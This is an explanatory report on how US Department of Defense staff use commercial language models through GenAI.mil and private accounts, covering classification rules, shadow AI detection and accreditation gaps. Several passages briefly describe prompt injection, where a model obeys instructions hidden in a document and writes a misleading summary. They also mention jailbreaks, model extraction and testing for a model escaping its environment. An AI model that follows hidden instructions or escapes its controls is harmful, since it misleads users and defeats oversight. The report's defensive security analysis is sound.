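# Security Failures When Military Staff Take Up Commercial Language Models

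## How commercial chatbots reached military staff, and the information rules they met

Military and civilian staff of the US Department of Defense use commercial language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for much of their desk work, including emails, memoranda, performance reviews, orders and research. The department (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) first issued cautious guidance on these tools and later ordered all staff to use them. By September 2026, more than half of its 3 million people had tried the models on its official portal, GenAI.mil. Law or regulation protects much of the information they handle, and whether it stays protected depends largely on what each person gives to a model.

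### What a model does with text

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. It calculates from the whole input which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the reply is complete. The input, called the prompt, is everything the user types, pastes or uploads. Chat software normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so a paragraph pasted at the start may still be part of the prompt an hour later.

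The large commercial models run in data centers, so a prompt leaves the user's machine, and the service that receives it may store it. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). A prompt does not itself change the model. Its contents can enter the model only if the supplier later trains on stored conversations, and users cannot tell from the chat window whether the supplier does.

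Retrieval means looking up files or web pages and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. If a clerk asks which forms a transfer requires, for example, software searches the unit's files and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt. The prompt then contains text that the clerk didn't type and may never have read. Some of that text can come from outside the organization. At launch, Gemini on GenAI.mil drew on stored web pages unless the user switched that off, according to a defense official cited in *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), an article from the defense technology news site DefenseScoop.

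An agent is a language model set up to take steps by itself. The model writes a command, such as one to search a folder. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the task is finished. Someone may catch a chatbot's mistake on the screen, but an agent may have already acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email.

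### The ladder of information

Not all unclassified information can be shared freely. The least restricted kind is information that officials have approved for public release. Regulations call the next level "uncontrolled unclassified information". No secrecy or control rule covers it, but agencies must still handle it under the federal information security law. Most routine internal notes fall into this category.

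The next level is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines it as information that the government holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Personal and health data are common examples. Above CUI is classified information, which is graded Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its disclosure could harm national security.

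Under the regulation, handling CUI includes re-using it, and re-use includes restating or paraphrasing it in a new document. A staff officer who rewords a controlled report and asks a model to polish the result has still handled CUI. A disclosure can be unauthorized even if the officer didn't intend it.

For cloud services, the Pentagon translates this ladder into impact levels, which grade a service by how sensitive the data on it may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, sets out the rules in a security guide, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). The levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

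| Information | Example | Lowest cloud level |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for public release | a press release | IL2 |
| Unclassified, no controls, not yet released | a routine meeting note | IL2 |
| CUI | a personnel or medical record | IL4 |
| Unclassified national security information | data from an unclassified command system | IL5 |
| Confidential and Secret | a war plan | IL6 |
| Top Secret and special access programs | some intelligence sources | outside the scale, on separate networks |

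The line between IL4 and IL5 causes the most confusion because both levels allow CUI. The DISA rules in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* let a system's owner put CUI on a service at either level but require IL5 for unclassified national security information. GenAI.mil is certified at IL5, so its users may enter CUI but not Secret documents, however well the portal protects them.

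### Three routes to a model

Use of these tools spreads from the bottom up when individual staff members decide, task by task, what to give a model. Staff reach the models by three routes, and each puts the security officer in a different position.

The simplest route is a personal account. A soldier opens ChatGPT on a phone or home computer and pastes in the text of an award recommendation. The organization has no contract with the supplier for that account and no record of the prompt. DefenseScoop's sources said that troops had been using commercial models this way for administrative work well before GenAI.mil, and one official worried about what information had already spilled into them.

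Some staff reach a model through a feature inside software that their organization approved long ago. The supplier ships an update that adds a "summarize" button beside the inbox, and the user opens no new account and may not realize that a model is involved. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying "AI is getting put into everything." He added that this scared him, though mainly because the department lacks the computing capacity.

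Finally, on an official platform, the department has picked the suppliers and checked the hosting, and users choose what they do there. GenAI.mil is one such platform, though its adoption was only partly bottom-up. Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to log in, learn the platform and work it into their daily routine immediately, as Arroyo reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025). Beyond general examples such as writing documents and doing research, he left the uses to them. A corporal using GenAI.mil therefore still has to decide whether a range safety plan belongs in the prompt, much as on a private account, although the platform may lawfully hold more information.

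### From ChatGPT to the services' own tools

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview in late 2022. When some experts called for a pause in developing such systems, Pentagon leaders urged their workforce not to join in, arguing that a halt could let adversaries get ahead. In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima, a temporary group inside the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), to evaluate and guide the department's use of generative AI.

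The task force's first product was interim guidance for the whole department. The text was internal, but a spokesperson described its main points for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The guidance did not ban public tools outright, but staff could not enter classified information or CUI into them, and anything they did enter needed prior approval for public release. Staff remained accountable for whatever they did with the output.

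The release condition is much stricter than a ban on CUI because it also excludes all ordinary internal notes that carry no marking. The task force's commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, still saw a use for public models in writing first drafts and saw no need to block access to them. Under the guidance, a user could ask ChatGPT for an outline of a memo but could not paste in the memo itself, and compliance depended entirely on the user's own judgment.

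Meanwhile, the services built or bought their own tools. The Air Force had NIPRGPT, named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, and the Army had CamoGPT. Military users could also access Ask Sage, a commercial product, under government authorization. These tools gave staff a lawful place for sensitive material, but each had its own rules, and disputes over data ownership and purchasing slowed them down.

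Late in 2024 the CDAO recommended closing the task force. In its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the office asked for faster expansion of NIPRGPT and CamoGPT to avoid "inadvertent spills" when staff query commercial services. This reasoning assumes that people who want a chatbot will find one, and that a ban works better when they have an approved alternative. The office also asked for research on "classification by aggregation", where harmless items become sensitive when combined.

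Few people had taken up the approved alternatives. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department had roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration began. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the same number for December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Both officials were promoting the portal that came next, and neither figure includes people who quietly used private accounts. In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

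### The launch of GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. The department announced that the portal was certified for CUI and IL5 and available on every department desktop, and that all employees would get free training.

Staff first learned of the site from a pop-up on their government computers, with a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI." In one Army office, people wondered whether someone had hacked them, a senior official told DefenseScoop. According to an official account carried by Joint Base San Antonio, a military installation in Texas, posters and an email from Hegseth had cleared up such doubts by the next morning. These confirmed that the site was genuine, but users' other questions lasted longer.

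The first complaint was about training. A little over a week after the launch, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had provided no comprehensive guide or formal training for the platform, only a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force line unit said the tool had turned up by email one day and that he would not use it until someone told him which workflows it was for. The department had promised free training sessions, perhaps sincerely, but these users had not seen any.

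DefenseScoop heard that people were using the portal for awards packages and performance reviews, which are about named individuals. A user who had read that GenAI.mil accepts CUI, and who knew that personal data is a standard example of CUI, could easily conclude that a performance review was allowed, even though the one clear rule, a prohibition, suggested otherwise.

Several service members and officials also asked where their prompts went, who could read them, and whether the suppliers would train on them. Some said that without very clear rules on retention and logging, the platform could become a new way to expose information accidentally. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who founded the AI company EdgeRunner AI, expected users to paste in too much, including planning details, internal emails and tactics, because more context gets a better answer. He has an interest in raising this worry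 because he sells a competing kind of system, but the incentive he describes is real. A military reservist who used the tool for 60-day training plans said users had to find explanations of the terms of use themselves.

Others were pleased with Gemini. An infantry corporal wrote standard operating procedures for his whole company with its help, and his superiors praised him for it. A senior Army official called the model one of the best the department had provided. But a defense official said people were furious at getting less than NIPRGPT already offered.

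Most of these sources spoke anonymously, and a handful of interviews from the first days cannot show how common the complaints were. The Pentagon office in charge did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions. In early February 2026, the site still found that the department would say little about how it was resolving the concerns.

### Growth since the launch

By then GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users, a Pentagon official said in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026). Every service but the Coast Guard had adopted it as its main AI platform. The Navy made it mandatory, while the Army kept its older tools available. The Air Force began retiring NIPRGPT, which left that tool's users dependent on the new suppliers.

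The number of users reached 1.3 million in May and 1.5 million in mid-June. By May, users had sent more than 57 million prompts since December, or about 44 each. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported the June figure as daily users, but later numbers make that very unlikely. Users had also built 100,000 agents by April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and "hundreds of thousands" by late June, according to the CDAO (2026).

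On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added two more products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT Mil was added after months of security testing. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presented the choice as a chance to get a second and third opinion. Staff can now also put the same document into three suppliers' models.

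On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million of the 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million, roughly one in six of the workforce, seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He also said the department would bring the leading commercial models to its Secret and Top Secret networks.

Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that count to a top department official. The count conflicts with Mazol's lower total for the portal's lifetime. Mazol's total may have been some weeks old, from before ChatGPT and Grok could draw in new users. The two officials may also have counted different things. The half million is the more useful figure for planning.

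Based on Mazol's total, about two thirds of all users had joined by early February, within eight weeks of the launch, when the complaints about training and logging were recent. Many of them probably formed their habits then.

### What goes wrong

Sensitive data leaks when someone enters it into a service that is not approved to hold it, which the Pentagon calls a spill. A document or web page can contain hidden instructions, and a model may follow them as though the user had written them, because it receives commands and reading material as one stretch of text. This is usually called prompt injection. A unit that has built its routine around one supplier's model can suddenly lose that routine if the supplier or the government withdraws or changes the model. A model can also combine unclassified facts, such as leave dates, fuel orders and hotel bookings, into a summary that reveals a deployment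 none of them would reveal alone.

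## Finding out which AI tools staff already use

A security officer can't protect information without knowing which models staff give it to. Shadow AI means AI tools and features that staff use for work without the organization's approval. The term comes from the older "shadow IT", which means devices and services unknown to the IT department. Shadow AI includes the use of private accounts for work, and new AI features in approved software if nobody authorized to approve them has reviewed them.

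The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025) reports that defense staff connected their work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days in January 2025 before DISA moved to block the site. The article is a reprint of a Bloomberg story that relied largely on unnamed officials. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a chatbot that climbed to the top of Apple's download list. Its privacy policy states that it stores user data in China, under Chinese law. The morning after the block, some staff saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still open the chatbot, and the department's IT experts were still working out how many people had used it.

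An officer who searched only for visits to DeepSeek's website would have missed two groups of users. Some personnel had been downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations since the fall of 2024, and security teams did not stop them because they didn't realize that it came from China. Thousands of others were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, the authorized platform, whose founder said it did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. In a letter that Senator Budd's office (2025) published that February, senators asked the Pentagon how many employees had connected to Chinese servers and whether the app was gone from all devices.

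### How common shadow AI is

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents, but its shadow AI figures come from a narrower source, the records of data loss prevention software, which monitors company computers for sensitive material being sent out. Of the people who used AI platforms on those computers, 67% did so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier.

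Far more people now use AI, which may outweigh that apparent small improvement. Verizon counts 45% of employees as regular users, meaning at least once every 15 days, up from 15% the year before. The 45% includes authorized use, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). If the 67% also holds for regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI at work through accounts their employer doesn't control, up from about 11%.

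Verizon also examined 858,440 events in which staff sent data to AI tools that their organization did not trust. Source code, which Samsung employees also pasted into ChatGPT in 2023, was by far the most common material. Images and structured data came next, and 3.2% of events involved research or technical documents. The ranking may partly reflect which materials the software recognizes easily, and a personnel office would probably leak different ones.

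According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 7 September 2026 that shadow AI was likely to persist. It cited a higher figure, with 71% of UK employees having used AI tools their employer had not approved. The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, for which the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees in October 2025, at least 500 of them in the public sector. The 71% covers anyone who had ever used an unapproved consumer tool at work, while 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells workplace AI and used the results to recommend "enterprise-grade AI", so it had an interest in a high number.

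*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government staff use tools their organization has not sanctioned. All these samples are mostly civilian. Military staff face stricter rules and have had an official portal since December 2025, which should lower the share, but they also have more reason not to admit it in a survey. An officer with no local data could start by guessing that a quarter to a half of the staff use unsanctioned tools, and replace the guess with a count as soon as possible.

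### Searching the network and the machines

Web traffic from office computers usually passes through a proxy, a server that forwards requests to the internet and logs them. The officer lists the web addresses of known AI services, searches the last few months of logs for them, and counts how many different people appear and how much data each one sent. The number of people matters more than the number of visits, because one person can make thousands of visits. Large uploads deserve a closer look, because a pasted report takes up much more space than a short question. New services appear all the time, so an old list will miss some of them.

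A web address does not show which account a person used. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports that about 34% of the 2,000 people surveyed by the security company BlackFog said they used free versions of tools their company had approved. The company may have approved the product under a contract that protects its data but does not cover the employee's free account. The Pentagon has the same problem now that ChatGPT Mil exists alongside the public ChatGPT. The officer also needs a current list of approved tools, because the department announced partnerships with eight technology companies in May 2026 alone (Fortune, 2026).

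A model that runs on the workstation produces no web traffic after the download, so the officer needs an inventory of installed software to find cases like the DeepSeek code of 2024. Device management software can produce one. According to NCSC's 2023 guidance *Shadow IT*, the software can also identify unknown devices on the network, which the organization can then remove or bring under its control.

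The officer can learn something about the content from data loss alerts. The software compares outgoing text and files with patterns, such as a CUI marking or the format of a Social Security number, and raises an alert when it finds a match. A paraphrased report has no marking, so it raises no alert even though it is still CUI. An executive at Akamai, which sells security software, says that traditional products date from an era of file transfers and email, and that some may not check text pasted into a web page.

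Browser extensions need a separate check. Verizon found that in the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorized AI extensions installed. Many of these collect the pages a person visits to give the model context, so an extension can copy an internal web page even if the user never types a prompt. Administrators can list the extensions on browsers they manage, but not those on someone's home computer.

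AI features inside approved software are the hardest to find by technical means, because they often involve no new program, account or web address. The officer has to check each approved product's administrator settings, or ask its supplier, to find out which AI features it has, whether they are on, where they process text, and whether the original security review covered them. An update can change any of these answers. Agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil also run inside an approved platform and should be recorded along with these features.

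None of these searches can detect AI use on a personal phone connected to a mobile network, because the office has no software on the phone and the phone's traffic does not pass through the office's proxy. Verizon's figures also leave out personal phones, because they describe corporate devices. Employees tend to use shadow AI on their own devices, according to the International Bar Association's *Mitigating the risks of ‘shadow AI’*. A soldier can photograph a screen and have a chatbot read the picture without leaving a trace on any government system. High rank does not prevent the misuse of personal phones. In December 2025, the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) reported that the defense secretary had used a personal phone and the commercial messaging app Signal to send nonpublic information two to four hours before military strikes.

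### Asking staff

The officer has to ask staff about AI use on their phones. In a registration drive, everyone who uses AI for work fills in a short form within a fixed period, such as two weeks. The form asks for the tool, the kind of account, the device, the task and the kind of information involved. It should also ask what the approved tool can't do, since the answers show what an alternative would have to offer.

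Staff will register the AI tools they use only if they don't expect to get in trouble for it. The NCSC advises a no-blame approach, reasoning that if an organization punishes one employee, colleagues will keep quiet about their own workarounds and the security team will see even less than before. In its experience, most people who use shadow IT are trying to do their jobs and may not know they are creating a risk.

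Some answers will reveal that a person has pasted controlled unclassified information (CUI) into a public chatbot. A military unit can promise that nobody will be punished for naming a tool, but it can't promise to ignore a spill, and the form should say so before the first question. Anonymous forms would probably bring in more honest answers, but the unit couldn't compare them with the names in the logs. Even a well-run survey will miss people who don't trust the promise and people who don't know that a feature they use is AI.

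### Estimating how many remain hidden

Pentagon offices have disagreed about whether this sort of rule-breaking can be measured. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) recommended a department-wide assessment of how many staff conduct official business on messaging apps outside the department's control. The office of the under secretary for intelligence and security replied that it could not do this, partly for reasons of authority and privacy. It offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027, about whether leaders and supervisors knew of such use and had acted on it. The inspector general called this neither timely nor sufficient and pointed to established methods for measuring noncompliance. Supervisors also have a limited view of what subordinates do on their phones. The inspector general's public list still shows the recommendation as open.

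A single unit can get a rough number by comparing two incomplete lists, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the logs flag 120 people as users of unapproved AI tools, 150 people register, and 45 names are on both lists. Of the 150 who registered, 45 were in the logs, or 30%. If the logs caught the same share of all users, then the 120 people they flagged are 30% of the total:

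120 × 150 / 45 = 400

The officer knows 225 of these people by name (120 + 150 − 45), which leaves about 175 who are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that people on one list are as likely as anyone else to be on the other, which is rarely true here. Someone who avoids the office network because they know they are breaking a rule will also tend to avoid the registration form. If another 200 people used chatbots only on their own phones and never registered, none of the three counts would change, so the estimate would stay at 400 while the true number was 600. Phone use alone wouldn't cause this error, because phone users who registered as readily as everyone else would lengthen the registration list of 150 without adding to the overlap, and the estimate would rise to include them.

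The officer can also lower the estimate by accident. If the officer sends a reminder to the 120 flagged people and 15 more of them register, the lists hold 120 and 165 names with 60 in common, and the estimate drops from 400 to 330 although nobody has stopped using the tools. The registration drive should therefore run before anyone acts on the logs. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so 400 is best read as a minimum.

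### Why people go around approved tools

DoD OIG's evaluation drew on seven of its earlier reports, published from 2021 to 2024, about staff who used unapproved messaging apps and similar tools. The temptation to use commercial language models is similar, because a convenient commercial product is at hand and the official one is missing or awkward to use.

Staff who used unauthorized tools often lacked a suitable official one. When the pandemic sent staff home in 2020, some used unauthorized video apps and their own laptops because their organizations were unprepared for telework. At a logistics site in Romania that moved weapons to Ukraine, US Air Force personnel sent official information through commercial apps on their own devices. Their command had given them neither suitable equipment nor guidance on what was classified in that mission. The department's tools also did not meet all the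 needs of regional commands that had to communicate with foreign partners. In late 2025, the office of the chief information officer acknowledged that it still could not fully meet the requirement for secure unclassified messaging with coalition partners.

Other staff used the apps because they seemed secure. An encrypted app may protect a message in transit, but the department can't control where the message ends up or keep the record the law requires. Staff may make the same mistake about a well-known chatbot with a reassuring privacy page.

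Lack of a good official tool may not be the only reason staff use unauthorized ones. The inspector general investigated a director of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, who had used and condoned an unauthorized app in 2020. Four of 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people used it to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules. A better official app would not attract someone who wants to leave no record. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, which may give some staff a reason to stay on a private account.

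### A ban or an approved alternative

The case for a ban is strongest when the AI service itself is the problem. No staff training would have made it acceptable to send defense information to DeepSeek's servers. NASA also banned access that month, according to FedScoop. The military services disagreed on how far to go. The Navy prohibited any use of DeepSeek, while an Army memo of June 2024 had urged commands to write their own rules for generative AI and discouraged outright bans.

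Bans are hard to enforce across a whole class of tools. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, told Infosecurity Magazine that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". According to the inspector general, Pentagon leaders repeated their information security rules in memorandums from 2016 to 2023, including the ban on sending nonpublic information through unapproved messaging services, but staff kept using those services. This doesn't prove that the ban had no effect, because nobody knows how many more staff would have used them without it.

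The argument for providing an approved AI tool is that it meets the need that drives staff to unauthorized ones. Employees turn to unauthorized tools when the approved ones fall short or policies are unclear or too strict, the NCSC says in CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*. Among BlackFog's respondents, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, according to Digiworld's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*. Ask Sage is the best military example, since it gave thousands of people the DeepSeek model without the direct connection to China. The consultancy DNV predicts in *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) that organizations with easy approved tools will have fewer incidents than those with the strictest bans, but it offers no data for this.

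Supplying an approved tool doesn't end private use. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of employees said they had no approved option, while 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them from home. An approved tool gives the first group an option, but it will replace the familiar tools only if people like it. In BlackFog's survey, 34% used free versions of approved products, a sign of how strong the habit can be. GenAI.mil's growth to 1.7 million users shows that staff will take up an official portal, but some of them may have kept their private accounts.

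On this evidence, an officer should provide the alternative first, then block only the services that handle data unacceptably, with a notice on the blocked page that links to the approved tool. The proxy will still log attempts to reach the blocked sites, so the officer can check the result. If attempts fall and use of the approved tool rises, staff have probably switched to it. If attempts fall but use of the approved tool stays flat, many have probably moved to their phones.

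## Checking what a security accreditation covers

An officer who steers staff from private chatbots to an approved tool relies on someone else's security review. The review ends in an accreditation, an official's formal decision that a particular system may run with particular kinds of data. Before relying on it, the officer should find out which product and features the reviewers examined, which data the decision allows, and whether anyone tested the model itself or only the computers it runs on.

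### How a commercial model becomes an approved one

A cloud service usually starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the US government's common security review for cloud services. The supplier documents how it meets a fixed list of security controls, such as encrypting stored data and logging who signs in. The controls come from a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the list has Low, Moderate and High versions, depending on how much harm a breach would do. An independent assessor tests the controls, and an agency that wants the service decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the documentation and test results.

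In March 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. That August it promised to prioritize AI chat services for federal workers. Faster reviews suit products that change every few weeks, but the reviewers still mainly examine the cloud service around the model.

DISA checks the supplier's FedRAMP evidence against the Pentagon's additional cloud requirements and grants a provisional authorization at one of the impact levels. At IL5, the supplier must keep the government's systems separate from those of its ordinary commercial customers. Before anyone can use the service, an authorizing official, a senior officer or civilian who answers for the risk to an organization's systems, must also sign an authorization to operate. The official can attach conditions, and the authorization normally lasts no more than three years.

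Under a policy called reciprocity, another unit's authorizing official can accept the first official's test results and sign a much shorter decision instead of starting over. A May 2024 memo from the deputy secretary of defense made this the expected practice. Reciprocity works well for what the unit inherits, such as the data center and the encryption. But if a logistics battalion connects an approved model to its own shared drive, its official has to examine that connection separately, because the original testers never saw the drive, with its old folders and overly broad permissions.

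In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to its existing review process. It divides a system's life into five phases, from design to operations, and sets out ten principles, including automation, reciprocity, and continuous monitoring in place of occasional paper reviews. None of the principles deals specifically with language models. An officer may still encounter authorizations from the older process, because the announcement did not immediately revoke them.

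Congress wants faster decisions too. Section 1521 of the 2026 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets defense policy, requires mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Staff waiting for a usable tool will benefit, but an official with a deadline and no established test for the model may approve it based on the hosting evidence alone.

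### The ChatGPT Mil case

Tucker reported that work on ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT that could hold CUI, began in February 2026. It reached users about seven months later, on 31 August. In June an OpenAI official had expected it to be ready in early July, and Tucker gives no reason for the delay.

Engineers probably spent much of that time on the environment around the model. A defense official told Tucker that CUI could not go on a commercial model, so engineers had to build a separate environment. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the preparation "arduous". The team has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask for.

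According to the former official, DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, looks for ways that an attacker might get in or the model might get out. This account comes from one unnamed person, who was speaking about frontier models on GenAI.mil in general. Military Times repeated it without adding a second source.

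Neither article reports what the testers tried or found, so an officer can't tell from them whether anyone tested a model with a document containing hidden instructions. Looking for ways a model might escape its environment is a related but different test, because a model can obey an instruction hidden in an uploaded file and write a misleading summary without escaping.

The department said ChatGPT Mil is accredited for CUI at IL5. OpenAI said that data on GenAI.mil stays isolated within the government environment and that it does not use the data to train or improve its public or commercial models. For this product, that answers two of the questions users raised when the portal opened. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover models built for the government, so an officer concerned about those should ask to see the contract terms.

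The product will also change after its approval. The first release had chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular tasks), and the department expects to add more features. Reviewers in the summer of 2026 could test only the features that existed then. The officer should ask which later changes need a new review, who decides, and whether the unit will hear about new features before they appear.

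### What an IL5 decision leaves open

An accreditation limits how sensitive the data on a system can be, and a military service can set a stricter limit. According to Military Times, the Navy told its commands in January 2026 to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. The Navy's guidance authorizes CUI on the platform but prohibits personally identifiable information and protected health information. A sailor therefore may not enter a medical record or a performance review that names someone, although IL5 is high enough for both.

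IL5 also doesn't distinguish between tasks. The department told Congress in May that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete exercise operations order for US Southern Command's area. Nine writers finished in six weeks a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The same IL5 decision covers that order and a thank-you letter to a volunteer, though a mistake in the order could do far more damage.

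The following table estimates how far an IL5 accreditation addresses the main failures. The entries are judgments based on the cloud rules and on the little officials have said about testing.

| Failure | Hosting | Access | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of sensitive data | Yes for CUI on the platform, no for private accounts | Partly: limits who can sign in, but not what they enter | Partly: covers break-ins, but not users' mistakes | Partly: can catch intruders, but a forbidden upload may look normal |
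| Hidden instructions in documents | No: the user brings the document in | Partly: limits what the model can reach | Unclear: not a standard requirement, and no results are public | Partly: logs may help afterwards |
| Dependence on a supplier | No: a special government version may be harder to replace | No | No: a test of one model says little about its replacement | Partly: can detect an outage, but not supply another model |
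| Compilation of unclassified facts | Partly: protects the result as CUI, but not as Secret | Partly: each user may still be allowed to see every item | No | No: each item looks harmless |

Most of the weak entries have a common cause. Conventional controls work best against an attacker who breaks in or a user who exceeds their permissions. In the failures above, a permitted user often puts a permitted file into an approved system, and every control works as designed.

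### What Congress ordered

Section 1512 of the 2026 act aims at part of this gap. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, and the section gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of AI. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists threats that the policy must address:

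- model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model
- tampering with a model
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, which means copying a model or its abilities, for example by collecting its answers
- jailbreaks, or prompts that get a model past its safeguards
- attacks through the supply chain

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and set training requirements for the workforce. The list includes two of the failures in the table, data leakage and prompt injection. It omits supplier dependence and compilation, but it is open-ended, so the department could add them.

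The secretary also had to review the department's existing AI security practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026, which turned out to be the day ChatGPT Mil was released. The report must assess the risks of both authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. A thorough report would give security officers the department-wide view of unauthorized AI use that they lack.

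It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. Neither the policy nor the report seems to have been announced publicly or covered in the press, but section 1512 does not require the department to publish them, so it may still have met the dates. An officer can ask the chief information officer's staff for the policy, but in the meantime cannot safely assume that anyone has tested a given tool against the threats on the list.

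*What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes Section 1513 as a risk-based framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon must seek to work with industry and academia on the framework. The standards would matter most for a unit that buys its own AI tool, since they could require the supplier to provide evidence that the unit cannot produce itself.

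A third provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), deals more directly with the models. It orders a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write, by 1 June 2027, a common framework for assessing them. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and security, including FedRAMP, and allow the department to use other agencies' assessments. The team must also match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, which an impact level doesn't do.

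The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports military or administrative work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil, with 1.7 million users, very likely qualifies. If the department takes until the deadline, it will assess GenAI.mil just over two years after the portal opened.

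In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays, which are additions to its catalog of security controls for particular kinds of system. They would cover chat assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. FedRAMP and the Pentagon already take their controls from this catalog, so once the overlays are finished, accreditors could use them in an ordinary accreditation without a separate procedure.

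Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a Senate bill that would make the secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The accompanying guidance would be voluntary.

### Who is left to do the checking

This work needs staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told the auditors that the program's central division was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers.

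As of February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report by the news site Bot Mutiny, says one of the ten was for an AI ethicist. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being reorganized. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were incomplete.

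The vacancies suggest that few people at the center can check how a model behaves once its hosting has passed. They don't show that anyone skipped a step in accrediting Gemini or ChatGPT Mil, because DISA, the NSA and the authorizing officials have their own staff. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The ten cases were hand-picked, so they can't be taken to represent the 378 that the department had reported by February, and some of them, such as automatic target recognition, are very unlike chatbots.

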